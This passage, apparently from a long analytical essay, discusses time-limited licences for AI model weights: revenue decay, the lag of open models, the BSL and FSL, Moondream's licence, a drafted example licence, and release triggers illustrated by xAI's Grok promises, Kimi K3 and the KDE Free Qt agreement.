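Percentages do not show whether a model recovers its costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit, after paying for the computing to serve its customers, during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. These figures cover all of OpenAI's products, and deciding which research to count towards GPT-5 is partly arbitrary.

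If that $2 billion were the first four months of a stream of profit that halves every six months, the stream would eventually bring in about $5.4 billion and would take about 22 months to reach $5 billion. If profit halved every three months instead, the total would be only $3.3 billion, and no protected period would be long enough to recover the cost. A short commercial life is therefore an argument for a longer period only if the model can still earn back its cost.

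### What retirement dates and prices suggest

Developers rarely publish revenue for individual models, so estimates of h have to come from indirect evidence. One source is the date a company stops offering a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page implies that, counting from the date in each model's name, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 and the small, cheap Claude Haiku 3 lasted about 25. Anthropic tentatively plans to retire its newest models no sooner than a year after release.

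OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, will have lasted 30 months when it shuts down in January 2027. The image generator gpt-image-2 will have lasted less than ten months.

A retirement date shows when the company decided to stop selling a model, which may be well before customers stopped wanting it. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that users who value a particular model have to switch. We also don't know how far revenue had fallen by then. If a company retires a model after 14 months, revenue halved every seven months if it had fallen to a quarter of its original level, and about every five months if it had fallen to an eighth.

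Prices are another source of evidence for choosing how long the restrictions last. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months. That is a halving about every 7.6 months. A developer whose model is no more capable than that has to match the falling price or lose customers.

But revenue depends on use as well as price. Lower prices may attract enough extra use to slow the decline in revenue, or customers may leave for better models and speed it up. Prices can also rise. On 16 August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first such rise for an open model.

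These two kinds of evidence make an h of about six to twelve months plausible for a large general-purpose model, and a longer one for small, cheap models, though neither measures h directly.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers might also consider how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months.

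Mozilla reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, using the evaluation organisation METR's measurements of the longest tasks models can complete. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

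The lag of about four months is the time an open model takes to reach similar test scores. A closed model's commercial life may be longer, because customers may have good reasons to stay with it. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. Closed labs also keep some of their best models unreleased. According to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects (not Interconnected), closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

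A model can also lose its lead sooner than the lag would suggest, because closed models compete with each other. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5's base model within three months. GPT-5 still kept selling for another year, so a model can have commercial value after losing its lead.

The lag between the best open and best closed models is also the wrong measure for a developer that uses expiring restrictions. Its weights are already public, so its main competitors may be other open-weight models, and it needs to know how soon one of those will draw its customers away.

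The lag matters much more for delayed publication. If a company publishes a leading closed model two years after launch, other open-weight models will probably have matched its scores about 20 months earlier. The release could still help researchers who want to repeat old experiments and customers who built products around the model, but it would do little to improve the best open models. To improve on them at the current pace, the company would have to publish within about four to six months.

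### Whether two to four years suits AI models

For a large general-purpose model, four years is too long and two years is near the upper limit. If revenue halves every six to twelve months, a two-year period protects 75 to 94 per cent of the total. By then the model will also have lost most of its value to outsiders, unless they have unusually lasting uses for it. A one-year period protects 50 to 75 per cent of revenue and makes the model more likely to still be useful when the open licence begins.

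A longer period is safer for a developer that does not know how fast its revenue will fall, because it can lift its restrictions early but cannot take back an open source licence after people have started to rely on it. Older models would also keep their value for longer if progress in AI slowed down. A long period may persuade a cautious company to publish weights it would otherwise keep closed, which still leaves the public better off. And if the licence restricts only competing hosts, most users lose little while they wait. These arguments are strongest for small or specialised models with few substitutes. The two-year period in the licence for Moondream 3 Preview, a small model that answers questions about images, may therefore be reasonable.

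However, a leading model earns most of its revenue early, and on any plausible estimate a third or fourth year of restrictions adds little. If models' useful lives keep shrinking, as Trišović found in science, the same two-year term will also cover more of each new model's life. Even device makers, whose uses seem to last longest, get better alternatives quickly. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before. Customers also value a shorter period more, because a business choosing a model today is more likely to care about its rights next year than in four years.

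The case for the shorter period is stronger for most general-purpose models, and about twelve months seems a sensible starting point. A developer with a specialised model could justify 18 to 24 months, but should have evidence from its own sales before going further. After a few releases, it will know how long its revenue takes to halve, which outsiders can only guess. A period twice that long would protect about three quarters of the revenue. Safety delays need a separate calculation, because a drop in revenue does not make a dangerous capability safe.

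## Writing the licence

A developer that has decided what to protect and for how long can adapt a standard licence or draft its own. Customers' lawyers usually find a standard text easier to approve. The obvious candidates are the BSL and Sentry's FSL, but both were written for software and lack some terms that weights need.

### The fields of the BSL

Version 1.1 of the BSL dates from 2017. Its full text is in SPDX's public catalogue of standard licences, under *Business Source License 1.1*. The licensor fills in five fields, and the standard terms apply to those entries.

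The Licensor field names whoever grants the rights, which should be the model's legal owner and may not match its brand name. The Licensed Work field identifies what the licence covers. Version 1.0 called this "Software", and MariaDB's *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* explains that the company replaced the word so that people could use the BSL for other kinds of work. A developer can therefore enter model weights without changing the licence's text, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights.

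The Additional Use Grant takes the most work to write. Under the standard terms, anyone may copy, modify and redistribute the work, create derivative works from it and make "non-production use" of it. The BSL never explicitly bans production use, but these terms do not permit it, and anyone whose use the licence does not cover must buy a commercial licence or stop. The licensor can use the Additional Use Grant to permit some or all production use. Version 1.0 worked the other way round, with a field called the Use Limitation, according to MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

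The BSL does not define "production". In *HashiCorp's New Licensing*, a lawyer's commentary on the Terraform switch, Mitchell (2023) considers "non-production" little more precise than "non-commercial", though technical people may feel it is clearer. The word is even harder to apply to models. Suppose a company uses a model to write code and then sells the code. The model never ran on a production server, but the company has earned money from its work. If the licensor enters "None" in the Additional Use Grant, the company has to guess whether it needed permission.

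The Change Date is the day the restrictions end. The Change License, which applies from then on, must be the GPL, version 2 or later, or a licence whose software can be included in a GPL program. Apache 2.0 qualifies because it is compatible with version 3 of the GPL. A licensor therefore can't choose a Change License that still forbids hosting.

The licensor may offer further Change Licenses alongside the required one. A developer might add OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models whose backers submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for approval in August 2026. According to the submission, in the OSI's *For Approval* thread, a single OpenMDW text covers every part of a model release and places no restrictions on outputs. Most users will recognise Apache 2.0 more easily. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*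 (2026) counts 223 of the top 500 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

### When the BSL's restrictions end

The BSL's four-year limit overrides any later Change Date. The four years run separately for each version, starting from that version's "first publicly available distribution" under the licence. Time that a model spends as a hosted service does not count towards the limit, because the developer has not yet distributed the weights. A developer could therefore sell access for a year, publish the weights under the BSL and keep the restrictions for another four years.

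On the Change Date, users gain the rights in the Change License and lose those in the original grant, which can leave some of them worse off. Suppose a camera maker ships a fine-tuned version of the model under an Additional Use Grant that doesn't require it to publish anything. If the Change License is the GPL, the company could have to share its fine-tuned version when it next ships after the Change Date. Apache 2.0 mostly avoids this problem because it requires little more than keeping notices and marking changes.

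### What a licensor may not alter

MariaDB owns the trademark "Business Source License". It lets others use the name and text if they make four covenants, or promises, to MariaDB and everyone who receives the work. The licensor must specify a suitable Change License and a Change Date. It must also enter either "None" or an Additional Use Grant that imposes no "additional restriction" on the rights in the standard terms. It may not modify the licence in any other way.

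The grant can therefore only widen what users may do. It cannot stop people from sharing fine-tuned copies, since the standard terms allow anyone to modify and redistribute the work. It probably cannot ban training other models on the outputs either, at least where the training is not production use. A developer that wants those restrictions needs a different licence.

Under the standard terms, any use that breaks the licence automatically ends the user's rights to that version of the model and every other version, with no grace period to fix the breach.

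### The FSL's fixed terms

Sentry used the BSL for several years before writing the FSL. Sentry's *Introducing the Functional Source License* says that the BSL has too many variables, and that the Additional Use Grant is the worst of them because each licensor has to write its own legal language for it. In effect, "every BSL is a different license", so a company's compliance department has to review each one separately.

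HashiCorp's experience supports the complaint. In August 2023 its grant was a single sentence that allowed production use except for competing hosted or embedded offerings. By October the grant was almost as long as the rest of the licence, according to Mitchell (2023) in *A Short, Simple Template for Scheduled Relicensing*. The grant also directed readers to a separate FAQ for "binding interpretive guidance".

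But this complaint applies only to the protected period. Every BSL product becomes available under an open source licence within four years, whatever the licensor writes in the grant. The differences between grants matter most to a business that needs to know today whether it may use the product.

The FSL has no field for the licensor to fill in except the copyright notice. In version 1.1, which appears in SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License*, users may do anything except make a "Competing Use". This means making the software available to others in a commercial product or service that does any of the following:

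- substitutes for the software
- substitutes for another product that the licensor already offered using the software when it released that version
- offers "the same or substantially similar functionality"

The FSL expressly allows internal use, non-commercial teaching and research, and professional services for other licensees.

The FSL's period is always two years, and the later licence is always MIT or Apache 2.0. Fair Source's *FSL* tells licensors who want different conversion terms to use a different name. It also says that each published version has its own two-year period, even if it is only a small change pushed to a public repository. If a model developer uploaded corrected weights after six months, the original files would become open first and the corrected ones six months later.

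The future licence is irrevocable, and it adds to the existing terms without replacing them. The camera maker in the earlier example could therefore choose which terms to follow.

For AI models, the difficult part is "substantially similar functionality". A general-purpose language model can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. A paid legal research tool built on the model does some of those things too, so a cautious lawyer might advise against building one. The rule is clearer for a transcription model but also stricter, because a paid app that turns meetings into text offers the same function. Sentry designed the FSL for companies that sell software as an online service, as it does itself. It acknowledges that the licence is not ideal for companies that charge customers to embed a library or run it on their own machines. An AI company that sells models to device makers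 is in that position.

### Moondream 3 Preview

M87 Labs released the weights of Moondream 3 Preview under the BSL in 2025. The model answers questions about images, writes captions and locates objects. Its predecessor, Moondream 2, was under Apache 2.0, as a commenter noted in the Hacker News launch discussion, so the BSL tightened the terms. The new licence changes to Apache 2.0 two years after the first public release.

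M87 Labs listed the model's weights and any "Derivatives" in the Licensed Work field, and defined "Derivatives" to include "fine-tunes, merges, quantizations, weight deltas, and other weight-level modifications or conversions". A weight delta records only the differences between the original weights and an altered copy. Without the definition, someone might argue that a delta falls outside the licence because it does not contain the original model.

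#### The wording that stopped a user

The definition caused trouble when M87 Labs combined it with the first Additional Use Grant. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, a user asked for a version quantised to four bits per weight, which would use much less memory. Another user had made one for their own team but would not share it. According to Hugging Face's *Quantization*, the second user quoted a term that forbade providing Derivatives to third parties, including through a "model hub", without a separate commercial agreement.

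That term appears to have broken the BSL's covenants. The standard text lets everyone create derivative works and redistribute them, and the Additional Use Grant must not remove that right. Users would have found this hard to spot, because M87 Labs left the covenants out of its copy of the licence.

M87 Labs then revised the grant. A company representative told the user they could release the quantised weights and apologised for the "unclear terms". The user did not reply, and somebody else eventually published a four-bit version. The original wording had delayed a release that M87 Labs apparently did not want to prevent.

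#### The revised grant

Under the new wording, users may put the model into production unless they offer it to third parties "on a hosted or embedded basis" to compete with M87 Labs' paid versions. A product counts as competitive only if it is paid and its capabilities significantly overlap with those versions. Use within a company and its affiliates does not count as competitive.

Also under the grant, a product that was not competitive when it launched does not become competitive because M87 Labs later releases a version of the model with more capabilities. This partly answers the worry that a licensor will expand into its users' markets.

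Moondream's Hugging Face page for the model gives examples of uses that do and don't require an agreement. A company can run the model for its employees, and a consumer photo app can use it to tag pictures. Selling a computer-vision API to other businesses requires an agreement, as does bundling the weights into a paid software kit with comparable capabilities. These examples probably help most users more than the legal definitions do, though the page states that the licence takes precedence over the summary.

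M87 Labs copied the new wording almost verbatim from HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023), and it doesn't fit weights perfectly. "Embedded" means including the work's "source code or executable code", and a file of weights is neither. Another sentence fills most of the gap by also covering products that need to download or access the work to operate.

Other problems come from HashiCorp's drafting. The main sentence forbids offering the model "in order to compete", which seems to depend on the seller's intentions, but the definition of a competitive offering depends on price and overlap. The exemption for unpaid products could let a large cloud company host the model for free to attract customers to its other services. The protection for existing products applies only when the competition results from a new version of the model, so it might not cover competition from a separate M87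 Labs product that uses the model.

PolyForm Shield, a standard licence that bars competing products, handles this last point better. Mitchell quotes its clause on new products, which applies whether the licensor enters the market with a new version or with another product that uses the software. The user may keep using the versions available before then, but not later ones. This is a reasonable compromise for a model because a product maker can often keep the same weights for years.

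M87 Labs also failed to update all its notices. The Hugging Face page still labels the grant "No Third-Party Service", although the revised grant allows many services for third parties. The documentation (Moondream, 2025) still says that commercial hosting or rehosting requires an agreement and doesn't mention competition, which makes the licence seem stricter than it is.

### What weights need that code does not

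#### A definition of derivatives

Programmers largely agree on what it means to modify or merge code. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that open-weight models can have a much broader range of derivatives, including fine-tuned copies, models trained on their outputs, and systems in which several models work together. A licence that mentions "derivative works" without defining the term leaves a judge to decide which of these it covers.

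Moondream (2026) defined derivatives more carefully in a later model licence, which has no end date. A model counts as a derivative if its maker modified, converted or merged the original weights, or if it contains any part of them. The definition explicitly includes adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. An application that only calls the model is not a derivative.

A time-delayed licence also has to state clearly when derivatives become free. M87 Labs included them in the Licensed Work and counted two years from the release of "this version". Someone who publishes a fine-tuned copy after 18 months might wonder whether they have created a new version with its own two-year delay. They probably have not, because the BSL's standard terms refer to versions that the licensor releases, but a sentence in the licence would remove the doubt.

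The end of the restrictions also covers only what the licensor owns. If a hospital fine-tunes a model and shares the result, the developer cannot put the hospital's contribution under Apache 2.0. Under the later Moondream licence, the licensor grants rights in the original material, and whoever modifies it may set terms for the modifications as long as those terms do not conflict with the licence.

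#### Outputs and training other models

A licence should state whether users may train other models on the model's outputs. The BSL and FSL contain no rule on outputs. The later Moondream licence claims no ownership of outputs and does not count a model trained only on them as a derivative. A model licence from the National University of Singapore (NUS) does count a model as a derivative if its maker used distillation or synthetic data to get similar behaviour.

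The NUS approach offers more protection in theory, but it could restrict people who pose no threat. One commenter on Hacker News had used Moondream 2 to label pictures automatically and then trained a far smaller model on the labels, which is an ordinary use of a vision model. Under a definition like NUS's, the small model might carry the original's restrictions, and its owner would need to know whether those restrictions also ended on the Change Date.

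M87 Labs has more control over Moondream's cloud service than over downloaded weights, and its terms for the service forbid customers to use it to develop competing models. The licence for the Preview weights has no such term, so a rival can download them and use them for that purpose. Because training on outputs is hard to detect, most developers would do better to allow it in the weights licence than to worry other users with a ban.

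#### Accompanying code

A model release usually includes code that loads and runs the weights, and this code needs its own licence. NVIDIA's *License* page for one project puts the code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under the company's own model licence. LibreYOLO redistributes Moondream 3 Preview for its own image-recognition tools. Its *LibreMoondream3* page includes the BSL text unchanged, identifies the exact revision it copied and makes clear that the MIT licence on LibreYOLO's code does not cover the weights.

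If the code also has to stay restricted, it should have the same Change Date as the weights. Otherwise users could receive free weights that they can't legally run with the developer's software. The OpenMDW submission reports that when a release has separate licences, developers struggle to work out which licence applies to which part, which is why OpenMDW covers everything with one text.

#### A definition of hosting

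The later Moondream licence expressly allows a business such as a bank to run the model on a rented cloud server. This might look like using a hosting company, but the bank controls the model and the cloud company only supplies the machine. The licence restricts services whose operator gives others general access to the model, and allows products that use the model for a particular task, such as finding defects in a factory. It also bars a host from avoiding the rule by splitting general access into several single-task services or by running a separate copy for each customer.

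These definitions are much longer than the FSL's, but they cover questions that hosts and application makers will ask. The boundary still depends on whether customers value the product's particular function or its access to the model, and people will disagree about some products.

### Separating the restriction from the schedule

Mitchell thinks developers create needless trouble by combining the restrictions and the schedule in one text. HashiCorp, for example, wanted a ban on competitors and a four-year delay. The BSL provided the delay but also banned production use, so HashiCorp had to add its own wording to undo that ban.

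Mitchell's alternative is a short notice that a developer attaches to each release alongside whatever licence it prefers. The notice gives a calendar date and the full text of the future licence, and it covers only that release. It makes "a present grant of a license" rather than promising to issue one later, and the developer cannot revoke the grant before it takes effect. Mitchell described this text as a development draft, so a developer should have a lawyer review it.

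A model developer could use this notice with a licence written for weights, such as one based on Moondream's later definitions. This would avoid the BSL's awkward production ban and the FSL's vague test of similar functionality. But customers' lawyers would have to read an unfamiliar combination, which was Sentry's complaint about the BSL.

Mitchell's advice to state the date in full is useful with any licence, because every copy of the licence then contains the date. If the licence instead says "two years after the first public release", users have to look up the release date, possibly after the developer has moved its repository or changed its name.

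### A checklist and an example

| Item | What to settle |
|---|---|
| Licensor | The legal name of the model's owner, and an address for permission requests |
| Licensed Work | The exact release and the files it includes |
| Derivatives | Which altered models the terms cover, whether people may share them, and when they become free |
| Outputs | Whether users may sell outputs and train other models on them |
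| Permitted uses | Which uses need an agreement, and how the terms treat rented servers and free services |
| Later competition | What happens to a user's product if the developer enters the same market |
| Change Date | A calendar date no more than four years after release, if the licence is the BSL |
| Change License | A named open source licence |
| Accompanying code | A separate licence, or the same Change Date |
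| Notices | A plain summary, which the developer updates everywhere when the terms change |

Suppose an invented company, Saltmarsh AI, plans to publish a general-purpose language model, Tern 2, on 1 March 2027. It sells hosted access and wants to stop other hosting providers from offering the model for a year, but doesn't mind what anyone else does with it. It could fill in the BSL as follows.

| BSL field | Saltmarsh AI's entry |
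|---|---|
| Licensor | Saltmarsh AI Ltd |
| Licensed Work | The Tern 2.0 weights, tokenizer and configuration files released on 1 March 2027. Derivative works include fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies, adapters and weight deltas. They do not include outputs, or models trained only on outputs. |
| Additional Use Grant | You may use the Licensed Work in production for any purpose except running a General Model Service. This means a commercial service, paid or free, that you operate for third parties and whose main purpose is to let them run or fine-tune the model for tasks of their own choosing. It does not include a product built for a particular task, or a copy that your customer controls on owned or rented machines. A product that this grant allows when you launch it remains allowed, whatever the Licensor later sells. You may use outputs for any purpose, including training other models.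 |
| Change Date | 1 March 2028, for the Licensed Work and for the Licensor's material in every derivative work |
| Change License | Apache License, Version 2.0 |

Saltmarsh AI would put its code under Apache 2.0 from the first day, in a separate file. The definitions fit inside the BSL's fields, so the company does not have to alter the standard terms. The grant only adds permissions, as the covenants require.

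Saltmarsh AI should test the wording on real cases before publishing it. A hospital could run Tern 2 on patient records, and a start-up could sell a tool that reads invoices. A hobbyist could upload a four-bit copy on the day of release. A cloud company could not sell an API for Tern 2 until March 2028, but it could rent servers to customers who ran the model themselves.

A paid writing assistant is harder to classify. Its users can type almost any request, so it resembles general access to the model, but they may be paying for the editing features. Saltmarsh AI could add writing assistants to its published examples, or accept that the licence will miss a few chatbots. Because the protection lasts only a year, accepting a few misses may be less trouble than arguing over the definition.

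## Choosing what ends the restrictions

The restrictions in Saltmarsh AI's licence end on a calendar date, but a developer could instead tie their end to an event, such as the launch of its next model. An event can follow a model's commercial life more closely than a date chosen in advance. But the developer usually controls the event, and may have reasons to put it off.

| Trigger | Who can check it | Who can delay it | If the developer fails or a buyer takes over |
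|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Anyone | Nobody, if the weights are public and the licence contains the date | The date still applies to published weights, but somebody has to upload withheld ones |
| Release of a successor | Anyone, if the licence defines "successor" | The developer | A failed developer never releases one, and a buyer may end the product line |
| End of development or service | Customers, who notice when updates or access stop | The developer, by keeping the model nominally available | Failure sets it off, but a buyer can keep the service running |
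| Funding or revenue target | Sponsors, if the appeal is public; otherwise only someone who sees the accounts | The developer, through its pricing and accounting | Sales may stop before they reach the target |
| Developer's own judgement | Only the developer | The developer | A buyer inherits the choice and may never make it |

### A calendar date

If the restrictions end on a set date, users can work out from the licence when that will be. If the weights are already public, the restrictions end without anyone having to act, even if the developer has gone out of business or been bought.

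The weakness of a fixed date is that the developer has to choose it before knowing how the model will sell. If it chooses twelve months and a rival's free model takes most of its customers after four, users wait another eight months for the end of a restriction that earns the developer almost nothing. The developer can fix this by opening the model early, but if the model sells for longer than expected, the developer has to accept the lost sales.

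A date does less for delayed publication, since somebody must still upload the weights. It does tell everyone when the promise is overdue.

### The release of a successor

A new model usually takes over much of the old one's revenue, so its launch is a natural time to lift the restrictions on the old one. Using the launch as the trigger also adjusts the delay to the pace of development. If the next model takes eighteen months to build, the restrictions stay in place for that time, while the developer is probably still earning money from the old model.

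If the developer never releases a successor, though, the old model never becomes open. This is most likely when the developer has run out of money, which is also when its customers most need the right to run the model themselves.

#### Musk's rule for Grok

The main AI example is xAI, the company Elon Musk founded. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said its general approach was to open each version once the next was "fully out". According to The Independent, he expected to open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. This was a public statement, not a licence term, so its meaning depended on what Musk considered mature.

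SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company now calls itself SpaceXSI. Most of the dates below come from its own list of announcements, SpaceXSI (2026).

| Model | Launch | Launch of the next whole-number version | Publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | August 2024 | March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | July 2025 | No sign of them by early December 2026 |
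| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not yet | No sign of them by early December 2026 |

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* was the first release and the most generous, putting the weights under Apache 2.0, although they came from the end of pre-training, before any fine-tuning for conversation. Grok-1 does not fit the successor rule, because xAI published it eleven days before announcing its successor, Grok-1.5.

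Grok 2 fits better, but xAI published its weights late, when the model was a year old, six months after Grok 3's launch and six weeks after Grok 4's. Sources also differ on its name. Çıtak (2025), in *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*, followed Musk in calling it Grok 2.5, while xAI's page for the weights, *Grok 2*, uses the older name.

Musk had promised to "open-source" Grok 2, but the licence does not do that. The text dated 4 November (xAI, 2025) makes permission revocable and requires commercial users to follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Nobody may use the weights, derivatives or outputs to train other general-purpose models, although users may fine-tune Grok itself. A later clause seems to contradict the ban on training with outputs by disclaiming any restriction on how people use them. None of the restrictions has an end date.

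The November text was a revision, but its main restrictions were not new. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) had already described the August licence as revocable, with limits on commercial use and on what people could do with outputs. The revision renamed the "Grok 2 Community License Agreement" the "xAI Community License Agreement", though the model's page still uses the old title. The November text applies to whatever materials xAI designates, so the company could use it for later models too. It has no list of changes, so any other differences are hard to identify.

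#### The promise to release Grok 3

When xAI published Grok 2 on 23 August 2025, Musk promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", or around late February 2026. A few days after SpaceX bought xAI, he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open the model, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

xAI does not appear to have published the Grok 3 weights by early December 2026, more than nine months after the date Musk gave. Its list of announcements, which runs to mid-October, includes the releases of Grok-1 and of the code for its programming agent, Grok Build, but does not mention open weights for Grok 3. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the Grok 2 weights. No public repository for Grok 3 seems to exist either. xAI withdrew Grok 3 from its API in May, and its notice, *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, offers customers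 only newer hosted models as replacements.

Musk's condition has been met on any reasonable reading, but Grok 3's weights remain closed. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 in July 2025, and xAI later withdrew Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 from the API on the same day. Customers who were waiting for the weights have little recourse, because the promise did not name a licence, give an exact date or allow anyone outside the company to enforce it.

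Even if xAI had followed the rule exactly, customers could not have planned around it. The gaps between whole-number versions were about nine months, six months and less than five months, and the current gap has lasted nearly seventeen. If a model's revenue halves every six months, restrictions lasting that long would protect 66, 51, 42 and 86 per cent of it respectively.

### How Kimi K3's dated promise differed

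When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service, it gave a date for releasing the weights. SemiAnalysis, citing the company's blog, dates the launch to 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the page where the weights would appear, counted down to 27 July. Moonshot published the weights that day, "as promised" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), but not under the open source licence that people had expected.

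The comparison with xAI is a little unfair. Moonshot had to keep its promise for only eleven days, during which its owners, managers and plans hardly changed, while Musk had to keep his through a takeover and several new models. Moonshot also had less to lose. According to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, a surge in demand within 48 hours made it pause new sign-ups, so it could not have served some of the customers who went to other hosts.

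The exact date still mattered, because anyone could open the page on 27 July and check whether the weights were there. Nobody could say on which day Musk's promise of "about 6 months" became overdue. Moonshot also met the date it set for K3.1 Pro in November, so customers now have some reason to trust the next date it sets.

### The end of development or service

Developers can also promise to open a model when they stop supporting it. This costs them little, since they no longer earn much from the model, and it helps the customers who depend on the model most. A good example is the agreement between KDE and the owners of Qt, the toolkit KDE depends on.

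#### How the Qt agreement works

In June 1998 KDE and Qt's owner, Troll Tech, created the KDE Free Qt Foundation. Wuebben and Eng (1998) announced in *KDE Free Qt Foundation* that each side would appoint two members and that KDE would have the deciding vote in a tie. If Troll Tech ever dropped the free edition of Qt, even because of a takeover or bankruptcy, the latest version would be released under the BSD licence, a permissive open source licence that lets companies put the code in closed products. The Foundation could also release Qt this way if most of its members judged that Troll Tech had stopped developing it and no new version had appeared for twelve months.

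Later contracts kept the twelve months but relied less on the members' judgement. The KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015) gives the Foundation a permanent and irrevocable right to publish Qt under the BSD licence, and the Foundation agrees not to use it until one of four things happens:

- Twelve months pass without an "Important Release" of the free edition.
- Twelve months pass after the company releases a version of Qt without a matching free edition.
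- Twelve months pass after the company publishes code intended for Qt without putting it under the agreed free licences.
- The Foundation's board decides unanimously to use the right, which requires the votes of the company's own representatives.

The Foundation must then tell the company which of these has happened and give it at least three months to fix the problem. If development stopped, the earliest BSD release would come fifteen months after the last Important Release. The company can't keep resetting the period with trivial updates, because an Important Release has to include bug fixes, performance improvements and new functions, to the standard of an actively developed toolkit.

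The agreement gives the company a strong reason to comply. Many of Qt's paying customers want to avoid the free edition's copyleft terms, and a BSD version would let them do that without paying. The company would therefore probably lose far more from a BSD release than from keeping the free edition up to date.

The company also may not transfer the copyright in a way that defeats the agreement unless the buyer first signs up to it. Qt has passed from Trolltech to Nokia, then Digia, then what is now Qt Group, and KDE lists the commitments each made. Nokia and Digia remain responsible for obligations that the later owners cannot meet. If the company breaks its obligations on the release right, the Foundation can ask a court to order it to comply, and the company has agreed in advance that money would not be an adequate remedy.

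#### Where the agreement is weaker

A company may plan to use the whole of a maximum delay. In 2020 The Qt Company told KDE that it was considering restricting all new releases to paying customers for the first twelve months. The forum thread *One year wait for release of new Qt versions* quotes Olaf Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's representatives on the board, as saying that the company blamed the pandemic's effect on its short-term revenue. A year was about as long as the agreement allowed. KDE could object, but the Foundation could not have used its release right simply because the company waited the full year.

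The Foundation's members also have to decide to act. *Changes to Qt offering* (Terrier, 2020) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the Qt developer Thiago Macieira pointed out that the Foundation receives the right to use the BSD licence and could pass the code to a single company instead of the public. The agreement protects other users of Qt only while KDE is active, because the company may end it if KDE stops using Qt or if 24 months pass without an open source release of KDE's main software.

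#### What a model developer could copy

The end of service is a better trigger for lifting the restrictions than the end of development, because most AI developers replace a model instead of updating it for years. Companies also generally announce when they will withdraw a model, and customers notice when it stops working.

A model developer could copy the central feature of the Qt agreement by immediately granting the rights to an independent body, such as a foundation or a group of large customers, which could use them only after the trigger. This would work well for expiring restrictions but would be harder for delayed publication. A body that held only the legal rights to a hosted model would have no weights to publish, whereas the KDE Free Qt Foundation could already get Qt's code.

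### A funding or revenue target

A funding target works when sponsors can see the total pledged. North Road's customers, for example, could follow the pledges that would start the six-month countdown for its map-conversion tool, and could bring the date forward by pledging more. If a project never reaches its target, the sponsors at least know why the work is still closed.

A revenue target, such as opening a model once it has paid for itself, is much harder to check. Outsiders don't see the accounts, and the developer decides which costs and sales belong to the model. In October 2026, for example, SpaceXSI began selling a single subscription that covers Grok, Cursor (a coding tool) and its social network's premium service. The company could assign almost any share of that income to a particular Grok model.

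A model may also never reach its target. If its profit falls fast enough, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5, it never recovers its cost, so a cost-recovery target would keep it closed permanently because it had sold badly. An independent accountant could certify the figures, but only a final date would guarantee that the restrictions end.

### The developer's own judgement

Some developers promise to open a model when they think the time is right. Musk's "mature and stable" test is as much a promise of this kind as a successor trigger, since nobody outside xAI could show that Grok 3 had passed it. The developer can always wait a little longer without clearly breaking its word. If the developer is sold, the decision passes to people who may never have wanted to open the model. A promise to publish once the developer considers a model safe has the same weakness, though the case for relying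 on the developer's judgement is stronger there.

Developers like to decide for themselves when the restrictions end because circumstances change, and a company that cannot predict them may reasonably refuse to commit itself. It would be more honest to call such a plan an intention, so that customers don't rely on it. A developer can also set a final date and keep the right to open the model sooner, so that a slow decision cannot delay opening past that date.

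### How a developer can avoid an event trigger

A developer can often avoid the triggering event without openly breaking its promise. Several of xAI's recent choices about Grok show how this could happen, although xAI had ordinary commercial reasons for them and nothing suggests that it made them to keep models closed.

The simplest way for a developer to keep restrictions that end with the "next version" is never to release one. Since July 2025 xAI has launched Grok 4.1, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. In November 2026 Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, and Musk was predicting that Grok 5 would beat a rival's model within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). If only whole-number releases count as the next version, Grok 4 still has no successor, although xAI has stopped selling the original version.

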